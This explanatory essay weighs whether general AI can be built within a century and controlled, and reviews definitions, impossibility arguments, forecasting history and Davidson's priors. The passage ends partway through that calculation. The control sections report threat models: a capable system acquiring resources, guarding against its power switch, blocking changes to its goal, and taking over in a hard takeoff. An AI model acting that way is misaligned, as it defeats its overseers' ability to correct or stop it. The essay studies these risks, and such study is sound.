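# Whether general AI can be built and controlled within a century, and why the pace of research matters for governance

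## The question, its terms and the two opposing arguments

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Narrow AI does one kind of work, such as playing chess. Superintelligence is AI that is far more capable than the best people in nearly every cognitive field. Researchers have disagreed since the early days of computing about whether anyone will build general AI within about a century and whether people could control it. Legislators, research funders and their advisers have to make decisions before that disagreement ends, because laws and research programmes take years to show results, and the pace of AI research determines how much time they have.

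### Where the question came from

In 1951 the British mathematician Alan Turing discussed both whether intelligent machines could be built and whether they could be controlled. In his lecture "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", he asked his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that such machines were possible. He said they would not die, could sharpen each other's wits and would soon outstrip human powers, so that "at some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control". He took this scenario from Samuel Butler's Victorian novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC talk the same year, he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as one means of control, and called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote". Historians still argue over how much of this was a joke. Turing gave no method for estimating when machines might take control, and said only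 that if it happened at all, it would almost certainly be within a millennium.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain and can replace human intelligence in essentially any operation. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel.

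By 2014 the literature on the dangers of general AI was large enough to need a review. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) opened theirs, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, by observing that many researchers expected general AI in the next twenty to one hundred years, i.e. between about 2034 and 2114. They cited eight works for this and did not poll anyone, so it is evidence that the view was common among people who wrote on the subject, but weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believed.

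### What counts as general AI

The field has no agreed threshold for AGI, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that scientists, companies and regulators can therefore propose whichever threshold suits their purposes. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about that moment, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that the launch materials did not formally claim that Astra meets this definition. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, without defining it.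 The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that this only muddied the debate and that Astra still fell short of the conventional definitions, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reported.

The choice of threshold can move a forecast date by decades, even within a single survey. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and staff checked, compare two medians from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. For "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, the median was 2047. For "full automation of labor", which also requires the economy to have put the machines to work, it was 2116, 69 years later. Changing the wording of the question while keeping the same definition shifted answers by ten to fifteen years.

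Forecasts on the website Metaculus show a smaller gap of the same kind. In early 2025 the central estimate for *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* was October 2027, against July 2032 for the first general AI system without the qualifier "weakly". The detailed rules matter here too. Under those of *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised*, a bundle of specialised subsystems does not count, a credible statement by the developers is enough proof, and the question's author and two AI experts settle disputes by vote.

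A third threshold is based on human psychology. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines general AI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities and assesses them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. On this scale, where 100% means AGI, GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. These figures predate the current models. Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, also warn that the score does not directly predict automation, because it measures the abilities of one educated person and leaves out economically valuable specialist knowledge.

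This section's definition falls between these. It requires the level of skilled people, which is more than general education, but does not require that any employer has adopted the system. Its boundaries are still vague. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares general AI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly plan to walk through it, although none of them could name the step at which they entered it. He adds that such a concept is most useful from a distance, and that people can already reasonably disagree about whether AI has entered the cloud.

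### Control and alignment

Reliable control means people can set, correct and stop what a system does, even when it is more capable than they are. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend. Alignment is only one route to control, though writers often use the two words interchangeably.

Sotala and Yampolskiy divide the technical proposals into those that constrain a system from outside, e.g. by confining it to a computer from which it cannot affect the world, and those that make it safe by its internal design, e.g. by having it learn what people value. This division shows the difference between control and alignment. A confined system that pursues a goal its developers never wanted is misaligned, but they control it for as long as the confinement holds. Developers can also lose control of a system that pursues the goal they intended when they built it, if it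 blocks every attempt to change that goal. That loss of control matters because they may learn only later that they asked for the wrong thing. Sotala and Yampolskiy give the example of a machine programmed to maximise the satisfaction of human preferences, which it does by altering people's brains until their desires are easy to satisfy.

They also argue that designing some general AI systems safely is not enough, because an unsafe one elsewhere could still do great damage. Safety is therefore a matter for government as well as engineering, since somebody has to ensure that nearly all such systems are safe or stop the others from doing considerable harm.

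### Three senses of "feasible within a century"

A legislator who hears that general AI is feasible within a century could be hearing any of three claims.

1. Nothing rules it out. No law of nature and no theorem forbids it.
2. Achievable effort would reach it. Some path exists that uses no more money, hardware and talent than societies could plausibly muster.
3. It is likely by 2126. The chance is better than even after allowing for wars, bans, dead ends and loss of interest.

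Each claim is stronger than the one before, and evidence for an earlier one does not carry over to a later one. For example, nothing in physics forbids a city of a million people on the Moon, but few people would expect one by 2126. Societies might also be able to build general AI and decide against it, which would make the second claim true and the third false. Turing's remark about the millennium helps show how far apart the claims are. If "almost certainly" means a 95% chance over the millennium, and the chance is the same every year, then the chance for the first hundred years is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. Even that figure assumes that intelligent machines will arrive at some point.

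Objections also differ in which claim they dispute. The physicist David Deutsch argues that human minds are already universal reasoners and that there will therefore never be superintelligent machines. Even if he is right, human-level general AI remains possible. Selmer Bringsjord, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy also cite, calls belief in AGI this century a matter of faith, unfit for science or engineering. He disputes the third claim, and the first could be true even if he is right.

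### The argument for early preparation

The case for starting now has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody may build general AI within the century.
2. Control does not come with it automatically.
3. Control research takes years, and so does setting up institutions.
4. Preparation must therefore begin before anyone is certain whether or when general AI will arrive.

The first premise requires only a real chance. Sarma and colleagues compare the position with that of defence planners, who may disagree about how likely an attack is but still prepare for it if it is plausible and would have grave consequences.

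The older literature offers a theoretical argument for the second premise, which Sotala and Yampolskiy report from the work of Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. Extra resources and continued operation help with nearly any goal, so a capable system that pursues its goal efficiently will tend to acquire resources and protect its own operation, whatever its designers intended. Such a system would have reason to guard against Turing's power switch. The argument depends on systems pursuing goals in this way, so it might not apply to a system built differently. It also gives no timetable or probability. Still, anyone who assumes that control will come as a by-product of capability needs to justify that assumption. Developers do not always make it. OpenAI, for example, abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Live Science reports.

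The third premise rests on ordinary experience. Ord's essay for Forethought lists foundational research, doctorates and new research fields among the things that take years to produce results. He estimates that a book takes about five years to go from plan to impact. When he first heard the phrase "AI governance", ten years earlier, one man was trying to found the field, which now has hundreds of practitioners.

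The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. It also requires that early work do enough good to justify its cost. Sotala and Yampolskiy concede that doing nothing could be reasonable if near-term AGI seemed extremely unlikely, if it were too early for any proposal to help, or if the proposals cost too much. They respond by comparing AGI with asteroids. A civilisation-threatening impact that occurs once in 100,000 years has about a 0.1% chance of occurring in any given century, and people generally consider preventing such impacts worth studying. General AI within a century seems considerably more probable. The comparison supports research well, since research is cheap relative to the stakes, but it gives much weaker support to a costly restriction on industry, for which a legislator would want a better estimate of both the danger and the benefit.

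A looser version of the argument appears in *Navigating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2024), which holds that doubts about feasibility and timing underline the need for proactive governance. But uncertainty alone is not a sufficient reason, since the feasibility of many technologies is uncertain and few of them need a law. Ord makes a tighter argument in Forethought, that the uncertainty will probably last until the events are close and that by then only the bluntest responses will be left, so waiting for clarity in effect means choosing those responses.

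### The argument against early preparation

The opposing case has the same shape:

1. Present research does not lead to general AI soon.
2. Nobody can study control well on systems that do not exist.
3. Rules written early may be wrong, and wrong rules have costs.
4. Governments should therefore attend to the AI that exists, keep watch, and act on general AI once its form is clearer.

Several distinguished researchers have defended the first premise. Sotala and Yampolskiy name the computer scientists Gordon Bell and Gordon Moore and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker among those who considered AGI remote. *Navigating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* adds the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 2018 that research had aimed at specific tasks rather than broad competence, and Marcus and Judea Pearl, who think general intelligence needs fundamentally different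 methods. Most of these judgements concern systems much weaker and narrower than those of 2026 and need to be tested again against present capabilities. Marcus has renewed his judgement, granting that Astra improved markedly in programming but, according to Expansión, denying that good benchmark results show the general ability to cope that people expect of a human-like intelligence.

The second premise, that safety work will be better tuned to general AI as the technology develops, is perhaps the strongest of the three. An hour of that work may therefore be more useful later. In 1951 Turing could think of using the power switch, but it is hard to see how he could have helped control neural networks that nobody had yet designed. However, the premise is a reason to delay only the work that depends on a system's details. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that nobody knows which sciences safe AGI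 will need, or how much progress in them. For instance, teaching machines human values may require economists, mathematicians and philosophers as well as AI researchers, and some of the problems they work on may need to be solved well before general AI exists.

On the third premise, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann regards ethical concern as a scarce resource that people should not devote to unlikely futures, and Daniel Dennett called worry about AGI an "imprudent pastime" because it distracts from nearer threats. Ord, who is on the other side, provides some of the better support for this premise. In the essay for Forethought, he observes that there were no large language models nine years earlier. A statute drafted then could not have described the models it would now have to cover. Ord adds that by 2035 the leading companies, the governments in power and the technology may all have changed,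 and concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be less keen on plans fitted closely to today's world.

Few of the sceptics recommend doing nothing. The jurist Richard Posner thought that dedicated efforts could wait while people gathered more information, and a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was sceptical of the risk but still wanted more research on it. The two camps can agree that general AI is possible and probably not imminent, but they disagree about how much warning there will be. Waiting is sound if the signs of general AI come early enough for people to respond. Sotala and Yampolskiy distinguish a "soft takeoff", in which AI systems become far more powerful than people but slowly enough for people to stay involved throughout, from a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system takes effective control of the world within a few years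 or less. The sceptics' advice suits only a soft takeoff.

### Three durations

Assessing warning time means comparing three durations. Time to creation (C) is the number of years from now until general AI exists. Time to control (R) is the number of years from now until methods for reliably controlling it exist and are known to work. Governance lead time (L) is the number of years from the first proposal of a law, treaty or institution until it has effect.

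If R is smaller than C, the control methods are ready in time. If R is larger, the world has general AI without reliable control for R − C years. A law comes in time if lawmakers propose it within C − L years. In an invented example, R is 20 years and L is 8. If general AI is 30 years away, the control methods are ready ten years early and lawmakers can wait 22 years to propose the law. If general AI is 10 years away, the methods are ten years late and lawmakers have two years to propose the law.

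R holds only if research continues from today, so a funder who delays research for five years lengthens R by up to five years. The periods can also run one after the other. A law that prescribes a particular control method cannot be drafted in detail before the method exists. In that case the relevant sum is R + L, or 28 years in the example, which reduces the margin in the 30-year case to two years.

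All three durations must also refer to the same kind of system. Someone who takes C from the 2116 estimate for full automation, and R from the problem of controlling a system at the level of an educated adult, will calculate a margin that does not exist. Each duration is also a range. Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, and his essay for Forethought gives an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. If such AI arrives in 3 years, a law that takes eight years will be five years late, while 100 years would leave time to pass the law, find it wrong and replace it several times.

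## Checking whether anything rules general AI out

If general AI were impossible, legislators could ignore it and attend to narrow AI. Several philosophers and scientists have argued that it is impossible, or at least out of reach. Their arguments can support three conclusions: that nobody can ever build general AI, that nobody can build it by a certain method, or that nobody can build it at a reasonable cost. Only the first would make preparation pointless, because researchers can look for another method if one fails, and what counts as a reasonable cost changes over a century.

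### The argument from the brain

The main reason to think general AI is possible is that a physical object, the human brain, already has general intelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) put this reasoning into two arguments with explicit premises. He defines "AI" as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, a lower threshold than the level of skilled people.

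One argument relies on emulation, i.e. simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A machine in this sense is a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of every organ other than the brain seem to. Chalmers supports premise 2 by arguing that computers can simulate microphysical processes to any desired accuracy, and that simulating a machine's microphysics is enough to emulate the machine. Premise 3 is close to true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone. This lets him set aside the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block's objection that an emulated brain might have no mind. Behaviour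 is also the right measure for governance, because a system that does a skilled person's work will affect the world in much the same way whether or not it is conscious.

The other argument relies on evolution:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution did so, people can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Engineers can plan ahead, which evolution could not, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. This argument is weaker if evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, as Chalmers acknowledges it may have. Anyone asking how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. Its appearance on Earth therefore proves that intelligence is possible, but is poor evidence that it is easy to produce.

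Neither argument gives a useful date. Chalmers stipulates that "before long" means within centuries, and he makes an exception for "defeaters", which include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. If emulation took 300 years, his conclusion would be true, but there might still be no general AI in 2126. In 2010 he also said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades but thought it more likely than not before 2100. That estimate was his own judgement and does not follow from the premises.

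One way to reject both arguments is to deny that the brain is wholly mechanical. If a nonphysical mind influences behaviour and nobody can copy its influence, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this strong form of it, though he adds that the matter is not entirely settled. A small doubt about whether general AI is possible hardly changes a forecast. Someone who would otherwise put the chance of general AI by 2126 at 40%, but who thinks there is a 5% chance that it is impossible, should lower the estimate to 38%.

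### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. If such a system is consistent and includes basic arithmetic, there is a true statement in its language, now called its Gödel sentence, that it cannot prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes people superior to any machine:

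1. Every computing machine corresponds to a formal system.
2. The machine therefore cannot prove the Gödel sentence of that system.
3. A human mathematician can see that the sentence is true.
4. Therefore no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The mathematician Roger Penrose developed a similar argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

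The usual objection is to step 3. The Gödel sentence is sure to be true only if the system is consistent, so the mathematician must first know that it is. People may know this about a simple textbook system, but nobody could establish it by inspection for a system complicated enough to match a whole human mind. The mathematician can prove only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent, and a machine can prove that too.

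Even if Lucas and Penrose were right, their argument would rule out only one method of building general AI. Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, and Chalmers points out that engineers could then build devices that use the same quantum processes as the brain. It is also unclear how much cognitive work the limit would affect. General AI has to do nearly all cognitive work, and a machine that failed only to recognise its own Gödel sentence could still draft contracts, diagnose illnesses and do most mathematics.

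### Embodied skill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began his criticism of AI as a consultant to RAND in 1964 and expanded it in the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to state it, and that programmers therefore cannot write it into a program. *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020) illustrates this with an example from the scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left steers left, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the speed and the angle of the fall. Few cyclists know the formula for this curve, and learning it would not help them ride.

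This was a good argument against programs made of hand-written rules, but it is much weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in 2016 without anyone having to spell out what players mean when they say a position has "good shape". It learned first from 150,000 games between competent players and then by playing against earlier versions of itself.

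Fjelland, a Norwegian philosopher of science, accepts that AlphaGo handles tacit knowledge, but only within an idealised world. He argues that intelligence in the human world requires knowledge of causes, which data alone cannot supply. Correlation is symmetric, so it does not show which of two things causes the other. Somebody has to intervene to find out. In London around 1850, the physician John Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 households among one water company's customers and 37 among another's. He suspected the water and sealed a pump, and the epidemic ended. Fjelland concludes that computers cannot master causality because they have no bodies and cannot act in the world.

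The argument has some force against a program that only looks for patterns in a fixed set of data. One such program told huskies from wolves with 90% accuracy, but its developers discovered that it was detecting the snow in the wolf pictures. But a program that controls a robot arm, a laboratory instrument or another computer can change one thing and record what happens, which is all that John Snow's method requires. Fjelland's other evidence is a chatbot called Mitsuku, which could not explain why it had called a question dumb. He also reports that in 2008 the chatbot failed a question about holding hands, but that it answered correctly when he tried the question himself. Failures like these show what programs could do at the time, but they are weak evidence of what is impossible in principle.

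Fjelland says that general AI is impossible in principle, but he argues only that computers will not acquire human-like intelligence as long as they do not grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world. If he is right, this again rules out only one method, because engineers could try to build robots that do these things. That could be slow. If each design needed a twenty-year childhood before anyone could tell whether it worked, researchers could test only five in succession in a century, although they could test many side by side and copy the first that succeeded.

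### The mathematics of complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a stronger conclusion, that no computer will have general intelligence. They argue that human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system, and that computers can run only mathematical models. In their view, nobody can model complex systems in a form a computer could run, because such systems change their own elements and boundaries, depend on context and do not settle into a fixed pattern of behaviour. They therefore argue that software trained on samples of a system's past behaviour will fail when the system does something new.

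Their description of complex systems is largely sound, but predicting what a particular system will do is different from building another system with the same abilities. Meteorologists cannot forecast the weather in London two months ahead, because small errors in their measurements grow too quickly, but their models can still produce realistic weather for a London winter. Similarly, an emulated brain would not have to think the same thoughts as the original, as long as it thought equally well. General AI need not model a brain at all, just as aeroplane designers did not have to model a bird. People also learn about a changing world from limited samples, so the novelty of events cannot by itself prevent intelligence.

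If the argument were sound, general AI could never be built on digital computers. The argument would not apply to machines made of living tissue or to other physical devices that do not run a mathematical model.

### The intractability theorem

The most technical of these objections concerns computing time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues assume that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human abilities could exist. But they claim to prove that learning from data could not produce such a program in any realistic amount of time.

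Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, the size of the input. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A computer that does a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to finish the second method.

The learning problem, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, features a fictional engineer, Dr Ingenia. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b that a human might show in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, present or future. A string of n bits describes each situation and a string of m bits describes each behaviour, so the set B of possible behaviours has 2ᵐ members. Some of these, the set Bₛ, are human-like responses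 to s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program responds to a situation as a human might. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat a guess. Ingenia's method has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. For example, if 8 of 1,024 possible behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 0.78% of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program needs to succeed only about 0.79% of the time.

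The proof that even this is intractable uses a reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to one problem would also provide a fast solution to another that is known to be hard. The hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies samples (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit, together with a number k and a promise. Either some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x without error, or no program of that length does appreciably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is NP-hard, i.e. at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody has found a tractable method and most experts believe there is none. The reduction then goes as follows:

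1. Suppose that a learning method M solves AI-by-Learning in a tractable number of steps.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to M, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and k as the limit on the program's length.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.
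5. This procedure is fast and is very probably right, because M will find a better-than-chance program if a perfect one exists, and there is nothing for it to find otherwise. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be like a human mind, or even like one substantial part of it, such as language. They call such systems "decoys". They also argue that engineers could not build the parts separately, since assembling them would amount to solving the whole problem.

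Even if this argument were sound, it would show only that methods that learn from human behaviour can't produce human-like AI with reasonable resources. Engineers who scanned a brain would have more information than Ingenia. General AI also doesn't need to be human-like, just as a chess program can win with moves no human would choose. Van Rooij and colleagues direct the theorem against the claim that AGI is inevitable, but the case for early preparation requires only a real chance of AGI.

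### Worst cases and actual cases

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the reduction. Van Rooij and colleagues define the learning problem so that D describes what humans do, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Step 1 supposes a method, M, that learns human behaviour, but step 2 gives M samples that may have nothing to do with human behaviour, and there is no reason to expect M to learn from them. The proof works if M has to learn from every efficiently samplable distribution, but then it shows only that some easily computed functions are impractical to learn from examples, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

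Guerzhoy shows the mistake by replacing human behaviour in the proof with labelled photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition. Every step of the proof stays the same, so learning to classify those photographs should be intractable, yet researchers trained a network to do it in 2012. The same substitution would also "prove" that no program can learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

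The underlying mistake is to treat the worst case as the actual one. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with the problem in logic of finding out whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. As far as anyone knows, this problem is intractable in general, but it is easy for formulas built from clauses of two variables. Proving that the general problem is hard therefore doesn't show that a particular formula is hard. Human behaviour also has a great deal of structure. For instance, chess players follow the rules of chess, and the scenes that people respond to have regular shapes and textures. Van Rooij and colleagues did not show that a distribution with this structure is among the hard ones.

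Some distributions are hard to learn. *The subset parity learning problem* describes a game in which one player secretly chooses some of the positions in a string of bits, and the other has to train a network to tell whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. The rule takes one line to state, but the usual training method, which adjusts the network in small steps that reduce its errors, is extremely unlikely to find it when the string is long. However, a program that assumes a rule of this type can find the rule by solving simple equations, with only slightly more examples than bits in the string. Computer scientists call such built-in assumptions inductive bias. Guerzhoy notes that nobody knows whether a suitable inductive bias for AGI can be found, and that nobody has proved that it can't.

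According to Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site on language and literature, van Rooij presented the theorem in a talk as showing that learning a model of human cognition is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". The abstract of the published paper doesn't include this qualification. The qualification matters because AI researchers spend much of their time looking for assumptions that make learning easier.

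Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that Ingenia's perfect data make the task easier than it is in reality, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some respects but possibly harder in another, by allowing an arbitrary D, so the result is not a lower bound on the real difficulty. He also considers repairing their argument by noting that people with pen and paper can carry out complicated algorithms, including encryption, so some human behaviour may be unlearnable. But if the data include the intermediate steps, the task may become easier. If the data leave out the secret key, no learner could predict the encrypted message, and neither could a skilled person.

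Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that general AI is feasible. Children are some evidence that it is, because they show that a learner with the right starting point can acquire human behaviour from limited examples within about twenty years. However, evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce that starting point.

### A test for new impossibility claims

Legislators can check much of a new impossibility argument without following its mathematics, by asking four questions:

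1. What exactly is supposed to be impossible? Copying a human mind, being conscious and solving every conceivable problem are all different from doing nearly all cognitive work as well as skilled people.
2. Would the same reasoning rule out something that exists? Put the human brain, or software that already works, in the place of general AI. If the conclusion becomes false, the argument contains a mistake, even if nobody has found it yet.
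3. Does the argument concern the actual case or only the worst one? A proof that some problems are hard has to be followed by evidence that general AI is one of them.
4. What would remain possible if the argument were sound? Another method might still work, and a prohibitive cost might fall.

The "no free lunch" theorems do not rule out general AI. They show that no learning method is better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. This rules out a learner that is superior on every problem, which general AI does not have to be. If the theorems ruled out general AI, they would rule out human learning as well. The average also includes countless problems with no pattern, whereas the work people do is full of patterns. The theorems still allow a good method for any particular kind of problem, so they give no reason to stop looking for one that suits human work.

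## Setting a starting probability from past research

No known argument rules out general AI, so a legislator needs to estimate how likely it is. Forecasters often make a first estimate, called a prior, before they look at current AI systems, and then adjust it. They start this way because a striking new product can make people overlook what they know about how research usually goes. People have based priors on expert predictions, how long other ambitious projects took, and comparisons between computers and brains.

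### The early forecasts

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play his imitation game, now called the Turing test, well enough to fool an average interrogator at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning. No program had clearly done so by 2000. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that interrogators took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time after five minutes, so his prediction was about two decades early.

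Later forecasters were bolder than Turing. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" (a superintelligence) before the end of the century. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation. All three were wrong, and Simon's and Good's errors were much larger than Turing's, because doing all human work is far harder than fooling someone for five minutes.

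These men were probably more optimistic than their colleagues. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up collection of public predictions, contains six from before 1980. All six predicted general AI in less than the collection's median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time. The 63 computer scientists whom the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed in the early 1970s were apparently more cautious, according to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*. The survey offered no options between twenty and fifty years, so we can't tell exactly how cautious they were. Still, it suggests that the famous failed predictions reflect who makes public predictions more than what the field believed.

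### A study of 95 predictions

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tried to assess the record of AI predictions as a whole. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50% year if the forecaster gave a year with that probability. This involved some guesswork. AI Impacts points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" could be recorded as dates 50 years apart, although people probably mean much the same thing by them.

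The predictions varied widely, often by fifty years. A third of them put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. A forecaster who chooses this range can present their work as relevant and will probably retire before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, when it might save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of it, which gave the theory little support.

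Their best-known conclusion, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they took a spreadsheet column to show whether each person was an expert, when it actually recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction. People who relied on unexplained expert judgement were therefore counted as experts, while experts who gave reasons could be counted as laymen. Good, Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), writing under the same title, confirmed the mistake and noted that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

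When Armstrong regrouped the predictions by what people did for a living, the groups looked different:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on small numbers. They also can't show whether people who work on general AI are optimistic because they know more, or chose the work because they were already optimistic.

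The mistake does not affect a more general reason to distrust the dates. Armstrong and Sotala draw on psychological research which found that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and quickly learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters are in that position, but people predicting general AI are not, because nobody has ever seen it arrive. The record of past predictions is therefore a good reason to doubt any particular date, but a weak reason to think that general AI is far away. People who always say "twenty years" will be right eventually, and their past errors do not show when.

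### Confident denials

Experts have also been too pessimistic. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago. Rutherford was right that the method he knew, bombarding atoms with particles, used far more energy than it released, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find another. People can be too pessimistic even about their own work. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew in 1903.

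People remember these denials because they turned out to be wrong, and rarely remember correct ones, such as those about perpetual motion machines. The famous cases therefore can't show how often confident denials fail, but they do show that a confident denial alone shouldn't push an estimate close to zero.

### Davidson's method

If experts' predicted dates are unreliable, a forecaster can ask how long ambitious research usually takes. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, imagines someone isolated since 1956, when AI research is usually said to have begun at the Dartmouth conference. Each year this person learns how much work has gone into AI and whether anyone has built general AI yet, but nothing else about the technology. Davidson asks what probability this person should assign to success by a given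 date. He defines general AI, or AGI, as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost, which is a somewhat stricter standard than matching skilled people.

Estimating a probability by dividing successes by attempts gives zero for anything that nobody has invented yet, as Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) points out. In the eighteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a remedy that amounts to pretending that one success and one failure have already occurred. After n real failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is then 1/(n + 2).

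Laplace's rule works badly for research. Before any failures, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, and it would have given the scientists at Dartmouth a 91% chance of general AI within ten years. The answer also depends on the arbitrary length of an attempt. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

Davidson keeps the structure of the rule but lets the forecaster choose the starting value. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success in the first year of research, before anyone has seen a failure. The calculation has four steps:

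1. Before any research, the chance of success in the first year is f. If f is 1/300, this is like having seen one success and 299 failures.
2. Each real year of failure adds one to the total. After n years, the chance of success in the next year is 1/N, where N = 1/f + n.
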